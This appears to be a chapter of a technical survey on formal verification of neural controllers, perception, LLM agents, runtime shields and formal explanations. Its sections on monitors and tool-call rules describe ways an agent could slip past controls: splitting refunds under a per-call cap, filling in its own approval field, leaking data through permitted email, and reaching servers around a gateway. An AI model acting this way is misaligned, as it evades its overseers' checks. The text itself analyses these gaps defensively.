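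The error in the sets grows from step to step. Suppose the first lane-keeping car starts within 1 metre of the centre. Its true offset is within 0.6 metres after one step and 0.4 after two. A tool that stores only an interval for the offset x and an interval for the steering command u loses the connection between them, which is that u always points the opposite way to x. Since u can be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, the tool calculates that x + u can be as large as 1.6. One step later its limit is 2.5 metres, which is outside a normal lane, so it raises a false alarm about a car that is steadily returning to the centre.

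Errors also grow when the set rotates. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores an upright box around it. At each step, the tool rotates the stored box and encloses it in a new upright box about 1.4 times as wide. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the square, which hasn't changed size. Specialists call this the wrapping effect.

One remedy is to keep each state as a linear formula in the starting state, much as CROWN rewrites a network's output in terms of its inputs. Here that gives 0.5x plus an error, and no false alarm. CLIPPER, the tool by Akinwande and colleagues, first calculates boxes step by step, then uses linear formulas where the boxes are too loose. If the result is still too loose, it can split the possible states into cases in the middle of a run as well as at the start. In two tests with a fixed number of cases,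 this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other tools on the 2025 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a competition for closed loops that complements the contest for single networks. These are some of their times in seconds:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
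| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no result | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no result | 3,941 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | no result | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result | no result | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result | no result | unsupported |

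CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 benchmarks. Four of the 12 properties are false, and for those it only had to calculate the reachable sets. It proved six of the eight properties that hold, while CORA proved five. CORA is faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because its sets can rotate and CLIPPER's boxes can't. No tool in the comparison solved the docking or quadrotor problem. Docking has only four state variables, so the number of variables can't fully explain these failures.

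*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which had four tools and kept the same 12 benchmarks. The controllers are small, with five layers of 20 neurons for cruise control and a single layer of 500 for the unicycle.

The regions are often small too. The unicycle starts in a 0.05 by 0.05 square, with its heading and speed each known to within 0.01. Covering a 1 by 1 square, every heading and a range of speeds one unit wide would take about 25 million boxes of this size. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes, and the property to prove is that the gap stays large enough for the next five seconds. The proof does not cover what happens after that, when the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second.

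One of the benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop system related to the ACAS Xu networks. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each issues advice on climbing or descending. The advice at one second determines which network runs at the next. The model also includes the pilot, who can choose among several accelerations after some advisories. The property is that the aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The single-network properties could show that an alarm sounds, but this one also covers whether it sounds in time.

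Different tools can also verify slightly different systems under the same name, so interpreting a result requires knowing which model the tool used. Akinwande and colleagues divided time into steps and approximated the motion from one step to the next, so their proofs don't cover the moments between steps. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second would cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide in about half a second, which could fall entirely between two checks one second apart. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks come from continuous-time equations with a controller that updates at intervals, but immrax treats the controller as if it responded continuously. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies this continuous case for a taxiing aircraft.

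Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (February 2026) reviews 46 studies that apply formal methods to learned systems. It lists scalability and limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps, and the ARCH-COMP benchmarks have the same limitations.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Engineers usually compute reachable sets only up to a fixed time horizon. To prove a property for all future time, they can look for a function that acts as a certificate.

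A *Lyapunov function* shows that a system settles at a target state. Write next(x) for the state one step after x, and let the target be 0. The function V must satisfy

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every x ≠ 0

V(next(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0

If these conditions hold on a bounded region that the system can't leave, and V and next are continuous, then every run that starts there approaches 0. In continuous time, where the system follows ẋ = f(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, which means V falls along every path.

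Without the network's error, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step for the first lane-keeping car, where next(x) = 0.5x. For the second car, where next(x) = −1.5x, V grows by a factor of 2.25 at each step. With the error of 0.1 included, V for the first car is only certain to fall while the offset is more than 0.2 metres. The certificate then shows that the car approaches a band within 0.2 metres of the centre, which is enough for staying in a lane.

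A *barrier certificate* shows that a system never reaches an unsafe state. The function B must satisfy

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next(x)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance

For a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre and must stay within 1.8 metres, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. The first two conditions clearly hold. The third holds because an offset of at most 1 leads to an offset of at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 at the next step, so B is negative there. The car can therefore never leave the lane. In continuous time, a simple sufficient version of the third condition is ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state.

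Each condition concerns a single step, so certificates reduce a question about all time to one that verifiers for single networks can often answer. The engineer combines the controller, a model of the physics and the function B into one network and asks the verifier for a counterexample to each condition. B can be a trained network, as in the two-dimensional drone benchmark. Training may produce a poor candidate, but the verifier then rejects it, so the guarantee does not depend on the training.

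Finding a suitable function is the hard part. If a candidate fails, the system may be unsafe, or a different function might work. Verifiers also often report spurious counterexamples. For example, B(x) = |x| − 1.8 satisfies all three conditions for the first car if unsafe means strictly beyond 1.8 metres, but a verifier with loose bounds on the network might only prove that the next offset is below 1.9, and so report a violation that cannot occur.

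### Cameras and perception contracts

All these methods require a model of the controller's inputs. A distance sensor with a known error is easy to model, but a camera is hard because its images depend on light, rain, road surface and everything else in view.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign avoids modelling the images. Their *perception contract* sets limits on how wrong the vision system may be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a vision system h, which turns the true state x and environment e into an estimate h(x, e). The controller g turns this estimate into a command, and f gives the next state. The contract M assigns to each state a set of permitted estimates. For a set R of safe states and a set E of environments, it must satisfy

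conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and e in E

correctness: f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for every x in R

Correctness means that the system stays in R for every estimate the vision system is permitted to return. In the lane-keeping example, suppose R is the set of offsets of at most 1 metre and the camera is wrong by up to m metres. The next offset is at most 0.5 + 0.5m + 0.1, which stays within 1 metre if m ≤ 0.8. The contract therefore permits errors of up to 0.8 metres, and this half of the argument is a proof.

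Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the idea to driving with a speedometer that may be off by 5 miles per hour. The driver can still avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

The other half, conformance, rests on data, because nobody has proved that the network's error stays below 0.8 metres in every fog. The group instead checks the error on recorded or simulated images. Even after 10,000 independent tests without a violation, the violation rate could be about 0.03%, and a car that processes 20 images a second could then break the contract about 20 times an hour. Most of these violations would probably be harmless, since one bad image seldom causes a crash, but the proof doesn't cover them. Consecutive images in a patch of fog are also likely to be wrong together, which is worse than the same number of scattered errors.

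The set E is also an assumption. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the environmental factors that matter, such as rain or fog. If the experts leave out low sun, a contract checked only on the listed factors does not cover it.

To test what happens when conformance fails, Miao and colleagues built 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which a car using the vision networks YOLO and LaneNet violated safety. They then used the contract in reverse, calculating from each estimate which true states could have produced it and having the controller act on the riskiest one. Because the exact reverse contract is hard to compute, they learned it from data. The method restored safety in 33 of the 45 scenarios and made the corrected journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to places where the learned contract does not fully conform. They call the guarantee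 "semi-formal", which is a fair description.

In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year. According to Nautilus, simulations had shown better alignment with the runway.

### Language-model agents as Markov chains

An agent driven by a language model also works in a loop. It plans, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it succeeds or fails. Recent work treats these runs as a Markov chain, so the methods above can calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to finish within 20 steps.

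In principle, a Markov chain can represent exactly how a language model generates a single piece of text from a fixed prompt. The state is all the text so far, and the model gives the probability of each next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL to this chain. The checking has to be bounded because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different two-token continuations.

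To model a whole agent, researchers group situations into a few states and use recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses states that experts define for each domain and counts the agent's moves between them. It adds a small constant to the count of every move that makes sense in the domain, so that moves missing from the limited recordings don't get a probability of zero. *ProbGuard* is mainly meant to issue warnings while the agent runs.

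TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), finds the states automatically by grouping steps with similar features, such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. The motivating example is a refund agent that passes 72% of its benchmark tasks. Its developers want to know how it would do with more steps or an extra search tool, which they can't tell from a single pass rate.

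The added constants are a statistical convention, but they can change the verdict on the same agent. Suppose an engineer has observed the degraded state in the small chain 100 times, with 50 recoveries, 40 finishes and 10 failures. Adding 1 to each possible outcome, as TraceToChain does, raises the failure rate from 10% to 10.6%. With the normal state unchanged, the probability of failing on a job becomes 2.05%, and the checker reports that the 2% property is violated.

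The larger assumption is that the probabilities of future events depend only on the current state. Suppose an agent retries a failed login. Half the time, the server is briefly busy and each retry works with probability 0.9. The other half, the password has expired and no retry will work. The first retry works 45% of the time. A chain with one "retry" state and this probability predicts that three retries in a row will fail in 17% of cases, but the real figure is about 50%.

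TraceToChain includes two tests of whether the chain fits the runs. The first compares the predicted and observed times to success, and the second checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. On 15 simulated sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two, only the second test detected the problem, and it did so every time. If the chain fails either test, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends against using it for reliability claims.

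There is no evidence yet that real agents pass. The main validation used simulated versions of seven agent frameworks, with 200 runs to fit each chain and 200 to test it. The predicted probability of success by each step was within 0.053 of the observed figure. But the simulated runs were generated from Markov chains with some noise, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a chain where one exists. The paper states this limit and leaves recorded runs from real benchmarks to future work.

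Even a chain that fits last month's runs may not describe next month's. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) explains that users' goals and tool results are choices by the environment, so the agent is part of an MDP, which becomes a Markov chain only once something fixes those choices. A chain estimated from recordings therefore has the users and tools of that period built into its probabilities. If users start to bring harder jobs, and the normal state degrades 18% of the time instead of 9%, the probability of failure rises from 1.99% to 3.08%, even though the agent has not changed.

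Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that *ProbGuard* uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which cap an estimate's error with high confidence. The bounds are guaranteed only if future runs come from the same process as the recorded ones, and a new prompt or tool changes that process.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for the effect of a small change in the transitions. Suppose a tool update lowers the degraded state's probability of recovery from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises its probability of failure by the same amount. The formula's approximate version predicts that the success rate falls by 0.46 percentage points, which matches an exact recalculation. Its guaranteed upper bound is about 12 points, which is too loose to inform a decision here. The paper recommends using the bound to choose which changes deserve a new benchmark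 run, which seems sensible. But the formula takes the new probabilities, or at least the size of the change, as input, and a developer can't determine these from an edited prompt without collecting new runs.

The alternative is to drop the probabilities that depend on the language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes systems that treat the language model as an oracle that may choose any available step. The formal model of the message agent works this way, so a new prompt can't produce a step that the checker has missed. If a new tool adds such a step, the developer has to extend the formal model and check it again.

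This makes the result more robust but often much weaker. Suppose the agent in the small chain may do anything once it is degraded. In the worst case it then always fails, so the probability of failing on a job is 0.01 + 0.09 = 10%. This bound holds for every prompt, provided that the 1% and 9% come from something a prompt can't influence, such as hardware faults.

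## Enforcing rules while the system runs

An agent that may do anything once it is degraded has a weak bound, 10% in the last example. Engineers can restrict the agent by putting a small program between the learned component and the world to block dangerous actions. They then verify this program instead of the network or language model behind it, because if every action the program allows is safe, it doesn't matter which policy training produced.

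### Monitors

A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads a system's states and actions as they occur and reports whether the run so far violates a property. To check the message agent's rule, the monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether a human has approved the message. If the monitor sits between the agent and the mail server, it can also block the message until the bit is set. As long as every message has to pass through the monitor, no unapproved message goes out, whatever language model or prompt the agent uses.

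Blocking an action is enough to enforce a rule when doing nothing is safe, as with a draft that is left unsent. But a tank keeps draining while its controller does nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff. A monitor that correctly reports the car crossing the edge is too late to help. The car has to brake long before that, and working out when to brake requires a model of how the car moves.

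A liveness rule, such as "every draft is eventually sent", needs a deadline before a monitor can report a violation. One of the traffic rules in *ProbGuard* requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if the way is clear. The monitor starts a countdown when the light turns green, cancels it if the car moves, and reports a violation if the countdown runs out.

### Computing a shield

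A *shield* is a component computed from a model and a safety property that blocks or replaces unsafe actions at run time. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with all the states that satisfy the property.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the final set.

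Suppose a neural network controls the pump of a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 9. At each step the pump adds 2 units if it is on, and demand removes 1 or 2.

| Level | Next level with pump on | Next level with pump off | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | −1 or 0 | On |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | On |
| 3 to 8 | Same or 1 higher | 1 or 2 lower | Both |
| 9 | 9 or 10 | 7 or 8 | Off |

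Every level has a permitted action, so step 2 removes nothing. The shield forbids "off" at levels 1 and 2, forbids "on" at level 9, and allows both actions at every other level. The tank never runs dry or overflows, even with an untrained network.

If demand can also reach 3, the pump can't prevent a fall from level 1 to 0, so the algorithm removes level 1. Level 2 can now fall to a removed level even with the pump on, so the algorithm removes it in the second round. The removals continue upwards until the eighth round, which removes level 8, the last one left. No shield exists, because a long spell of high demand would empty the tank whatever the controller did. With a pump that adds 3, a shield would exist, and it would forbid "off" at levels 1 to 3 and "on" at 8 and 9.

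The shield's guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If an engineer builds the shield for a demand of at most 2 and a demand of 3 arrives when the tank is at level 1, the tank runs dry even though the pump is on and the shield is working as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into their construction, which treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won for the system, and the guarantee no longer applies.

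Their tank example shows why a shield may have to act early. The water level has to stay below the tank's capacity of 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. A rule based on only one second of inflow would allow the valve to open at 97 litres.

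Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that allowed more actions would need a more precise model.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

A shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after it and replace unsafe choices. A shield after the learner also works on a policy that is already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues tried both arrangements on robots in small grids, a simulated car that drives around a block, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield they timed took 2 seconds or less to compute, because the time depends on the abstract model and the property rather than the network.

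The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. When a shield replaces an action, the agent can learn from both the rejected action and its substitute. But the shield has to stay on after training, since the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions.

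These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and their conditions favoured shields. In Seaquest, the network received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A robot's shield has to get such information from sensors, so perception errors can make it fail.

Requiring certainty is often too strict, as the tank with a demand of 3 shows. In 2020 Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and others published work on *probabilistic shields*, which block an action if it makes staying safe too unlikely. Suppose demand is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the shield looks one step ahead. At level 1, turning the pump on is safe with probability 0.99, and turning it off is never safe. Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, a set of lecture slides, describes two kinds of threshold:

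- An absolute threshold blocks every action whose probability of staying safe is below a fixed value. At 0.995, it would block both actions at level 1 and leave the controller with nothing to do.
- A relative threshold compares each action with the best one available, so it always permits at least one. At 0.995, it would permit "on" at level 1 and block "off" at level 3, where "off" is safe with probability 0.99 and "on" with probability 1.

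The relative threshold restricts each decision but does not limit the total risk. If the level returns to 1 a hundred times, the tank has a 63% chance of running dry on one of those occasions.

Könighofer names the size and availability of the model as the main obstacles. The computation covers every pair of state and action, which limits shields to small environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes some of the work for grid worlds. One function call generates the PRISM model from the simulated environment, so users don't have to write or read it, and the tool computes the shield once, before training. This is reasonable for a simulator, which the model can match exactly, but no function can generate such a model from a real building. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) instead learns a model from observations.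 The guarantee then depends on whether the observations included the rare events that matter, such as a demand of 3.

### Simplex

Engineers can also avoid computing the whole set of safe states. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a controller too complex to verify with a simple, verified backup. A monitor checks the system's state and switches control to the backup while the backup can still recover the system.

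In the lane-keeping example, the backup steers by the formula u = −0.5x, and the barrier certificate B(x) = |x| − 1 proves that it keeps the car within 1 metre of the centre if the car starts there. Suppose a large neural network normally steers, and the steering hardware can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 metres in one step. The monitor lets the network steer while the offset is at most 0.7 metres and otherwise uses the backup. The network's worst possible command then leaves the car at 1 metre, where the backup still works. If the monitor switched at 0.8 metres, the car could reach 1.1 metres, outside the region that the certificate covers.

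The certificate |x| − 1.8 also holds for this backup and would let the monitor wait until 1.5 metres to switch. A better proof about the backup therefore gives the network more freedom. The proof covers the backup, the switching rule and the limit on sideways movement, and does not depend on any facts about the network.

The arrangement needs a backup that is safe to switch to. For a software agent, the obvious backup is to stop and ask a person. This usually works, but it can fail halfway through a task, for example when the agent has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

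### Checking each tool call

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a program that transfers money or runs code, so a monitor can inspect each call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing the rules to enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider.

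AgentSpec checks each step by running an ordinary program that someone wrote, and it proves nothing about the agent. Its checks for risky code, for instance, look for patterns in the source text and do not trace how data moves through the program.

Wang and colleagues tested it in three settings:

- *Code.* They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits if one leaves out 58 programs that turned out not to contain the risky code. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.
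- *Household robots in simulation.* Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it completed none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- *Driving.* The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios.

A check took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the coding agent took 25.4 seconds. But the people who wrote the rules had read descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results are mostly evidence that the language can express rules for known hazards.

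Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model were worse. They caught 87.26% of the risky code. For the household robots, 95.56% of the rules' alarms were correct, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants, and another failed to flag a kettle full of wine on the stove. Some of the rules for code protected only the files named in the examples.

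### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard*, formerly Pro2Guard, intervenes before an agent breaks a rule. It estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses PRISM to calculate, for each state, the probability that the agent stays safe from there on. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example, an agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning. The language model may ignore a warning because it is only text.

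The experiments on household tasks, with an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, show how the threshold affects the results:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

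The strictest setting prevents most unsafe outcomes, but 87% of tasks end in neither harm nor success. The rate of unsafe outcomes is not enough to judge a monitor, because one that stopped every task immediately would prevent them all. Warnings seem to be the better compromise, although one task in seven still ends badly.

The driving experiments show a similar trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second before it. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would come too late to use. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

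These probabilities are only as accurate as the estimated chain. For the household tasks, a formal guarantee that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence, would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs per chain, but the experiments used 30. *ProbGuard* acknowledges this and presents the results as evidence that the monitor is useful without the guarantee. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover errors from a badly chosen set of states. The household monitor adds less than 50 milliseconds to each decision because it calculates the probabilities in advance.

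### Proving things about the rules

Access rules are much simpler than agents, so a solver can prove statements about them for every possible request. Google announced a verifier of this kind on 18 August 2026, for rules in its Common Expression Language (CEL). These rules control access at Google and in many cloud systems, and AI agents increasingly write them. The account in Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* includes an example in which production systems may use only ports 80 and 443. An agent simplifies the original rule

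`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

to

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

Because "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier translates the rules into formulas for the SMT solver Z3 and returns port 443 outside production as the counterexample.

Users can also state their own properties. In one example, the property is that the rule rejects any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The verifier finds a privileged production request that meets both conditions but that the rule allows.

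The verifier returns "verified", "violated" or "inconclusive", the last when the result depends on a function it can't model. Google claims that every reported violation is real. Soundness is a separate property that concerns the "verified" verdicts. The verifier limits how deeply it searches nested data, so a "verified" verdict on such data presumably holds only up to that limit. Digital Magazin reports that the tool finds subtle errors within seconds, but gives no failure rates.

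The verifier runs before deployment and doesn't monitor the agent afterward. Amazon Web Services (AWS) combines verification with runtime enforcement in Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and tool logs. A solver then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. People approve the rules, and a separate program checks each tool call against them and blocks violations. The agent can't change the rules because they are kept outside the software that runs it.

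In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argues that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake (the calculation gives about 37%). He says the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

This claim is too strong. The logic applies only after a language model has translated the rules from ordinary language into formal ones, and misinterpretation is most likely during that translation. If a person approves a wrong translation, the system will perfectly enforce the wrong rule. AWS vice president Shawn Bice is more careful in UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, where he describes checking all combinations of actions within a specified model. AWS also has a related product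 that checks chatbot answers against a policy. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well someone has defined the policy.

Greenlight can't yet be compared with AgentSpec or *ProbGuard* on errors or delay, since the launch coverage gives no figures for either. ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight* adds that AWS has published no prices and that support for multi-agent systems is still to come.

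### Harm that the rules allow

Greenlight enforces its rules at Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's gateway for tool calls, among other places. The gateway's own policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS News' *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows a rule for that gateway that lets an agent issue refunds of less than 200. The rule applies to each call separately, so an agent could issue ten refunds of 199, for a total of 1,990, without breaking it.

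A monitor can keep refunds within a total limit by tracking their running total. A model checker finds violations easily once someone has specified the limit as a property to check. For a limit of 1,000, the shortest counterexample has six refunds. Information leaks are harder to prevent. An agent may need both to read the customer list and to email suppliers, which allows it to send the list to a supplier. A rule forbidding outside email after the agent has read customer data would prevent the leak but also block a lot of ordinary work.

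Rules can also be missing. AgentSpec lets through any action that no rule mentions. Greenlight denies tools and network destinations by default, which is safer because someone is likely to complain about a missing permission, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. But this default doesn't help if a permitted tool should be allowed only under a condition that nobody wrote. A theorem about language models, covered later, shows that any finite set of guardrails can be evaded.

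A proof about the rules applies to the agent's behavior only if the rules are given accurate information and every action is checked against them. In Google's example, the rule reads a field that records whether a request has approval. If the agent fills in this field itself, a verified rule will allow any request the agent marks as approved. AgentSpec's check on transfers likewise depends on a correct record of who belongs to the family. If someone lists a stranger's account there by mistake, the agent can send it money without asking the user.

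An agent that can run code may be able to reach a server without going through the gateway. AWS notes that agents "adapt and find multiple ways to solve problems", so an agent whose call is blocked may well try another route. Greenlight can also enforce its rules in a sandbox, an isolated environment, which should close some of these routes. Whether it closes all of them depends on the sandbox's configuration, which the proof about the access rules doesn't cover unless the model includes it.

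## Explaining a trained model with proofs

A shield makes an untrusted policy safe without showing how the policy decides, which people sometimes need to know. A bank may have to tell an applicant why its model refused a loan, and an engineer may want to know what a network has learned before relying on it. Researchers have used formal methods on trained models to find the inputs that determine a single decision, to turn a network into a small state machine, and to prove how accurate a model is from an account of its mechanism.

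### The features that settle a decision

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if there is a guarantor:

approve = (high income ∧ no default) ∨ guarantor

The model approves an applicant with a high income, no default and no guarantor. The income and the clean record together guarantee this, because the model approves everyone who has both. Neither is enough alone. Researchers call such a set of features an *abductive explanation*. Fixing these features at their actual values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and no smaller part of the set does so. For a model π, an input v and a set of features X, the guarantee is

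∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ⇒ π(x) = π(v)

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. This applicant has two of them, the income alone and the default record alone. Here are the explanations for three applicants:

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no default, no guarantor | Approved | {income, default} | {income}, {default} |
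| Low income, default, no guarantor | Refused | {income, guarantor}, {default, guarantor} | {guarantor}, {income, default} |
| High income, no default, guarantor | Approved | {guarantor}, {income, default} | {income, guarantor}, {default, guarantor} |

The refused applicant would probably find the contrastive explanations more useful. They show that a guarantor would be enough to reverse the decision, and that without one, both the income and the default record would have to change.

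Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could change the decision while the abductive features stayed fixed, but fixing the abductive features guarantees the decision. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A program that has found all the explanations of one type can therefore compute those of the other type without querying the model again.

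### Finding an explanation with a verifier

A person can read the explanations off a rule as short as this one, but not off a neural network. The algorithm in Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, uses a verifier instead. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, it asks the verifier whether any input that agrees on the remaining fixed features gets a different decision. For the first applicant:

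1. Free the income. The model refuses someone with a low income, no default and no guarantor, so the income has to stay fixed.
2. Free the default record. The model refuses someone with a high income, a default and no guarantor, so the record has to stay fixed.
3. Free the guarantor. The model approves everyone with a high income and no default, so this feature can stay free.

One pass over the features is enough because freeing more features only adds possible counterexamples, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on still has to stay fixed at the end.

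The algorithm makes one verifier call per feature, and for a ReLU network each call solves an NP-complete problem. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, but a different set may be smaller. For the third applicant, the algorithm returns {guarantor} if it frees the income first and {income, default} if it frees the guarantor first. Finding the smallest set can take exponentially many calls.

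Ignatiev and colleagues tried the algorithm on networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two handwritten digits apart. With 784 pixels per image, computing an explanation took about 53 seconds on average, and the explanation contained 64% of the pixels. They found no smallest explanation within an hour.

The order of the pixels also affected the result. When the algorithm went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the pixels at the top of the image and kept those at the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues call this explanation logically correct but concede that it may give users no reasonable hint about the decision. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different explanation of the same decision. Both explanations are equally valid, so whoever sets the order decides which one the user sees.

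### Making explanations faster

Testing each feature separately and then freeing all those that passed would be quicker but unsound. For the third applicant, the income can vary on its own because there is a guarantor, and the guarantor can vary on its own because the income is high and there is no default. If both vary, the model may refuse the loan.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once using linear bounds from CROWN. The bounds give the most that each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead. If the lead is at least 1 and three pixels can reduce it by at most 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, FAME can free all three together, because the total reduction is at most 0.9. On a traffic-sign classifier, FAME took 7.4 seconds per explanation on average, against 185 seconds for the earlier tool VERIX+, and its explanations were slightly smaller (322 features against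 338).

FAME is fast because it accepts looser bounds. Its set is always sufficient, but it may contain features that a stronger verifier could free. When Boumazouza and colleagues used VERIX+ to remove these, the time rose to 138 seconds. They also produced explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10 images, which they believe are the first formal explanations for a network that complex.

A more important restriction is that the freed pixels may vary by only 0.01 on the traffic signs and 0.05 on the digits, whereas in the loan example the other features could take any value. If the network is locally robust at this distance, no pixel has to stay fixed and the explanation is empty, so Boumazouza and colleagues averaged their results only over images where the network isn't robust. Their explanations therefore show which pixels must stay fixed to keep the decision the same when the others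 change slightly, but not what makes the network recognise a stop sign.

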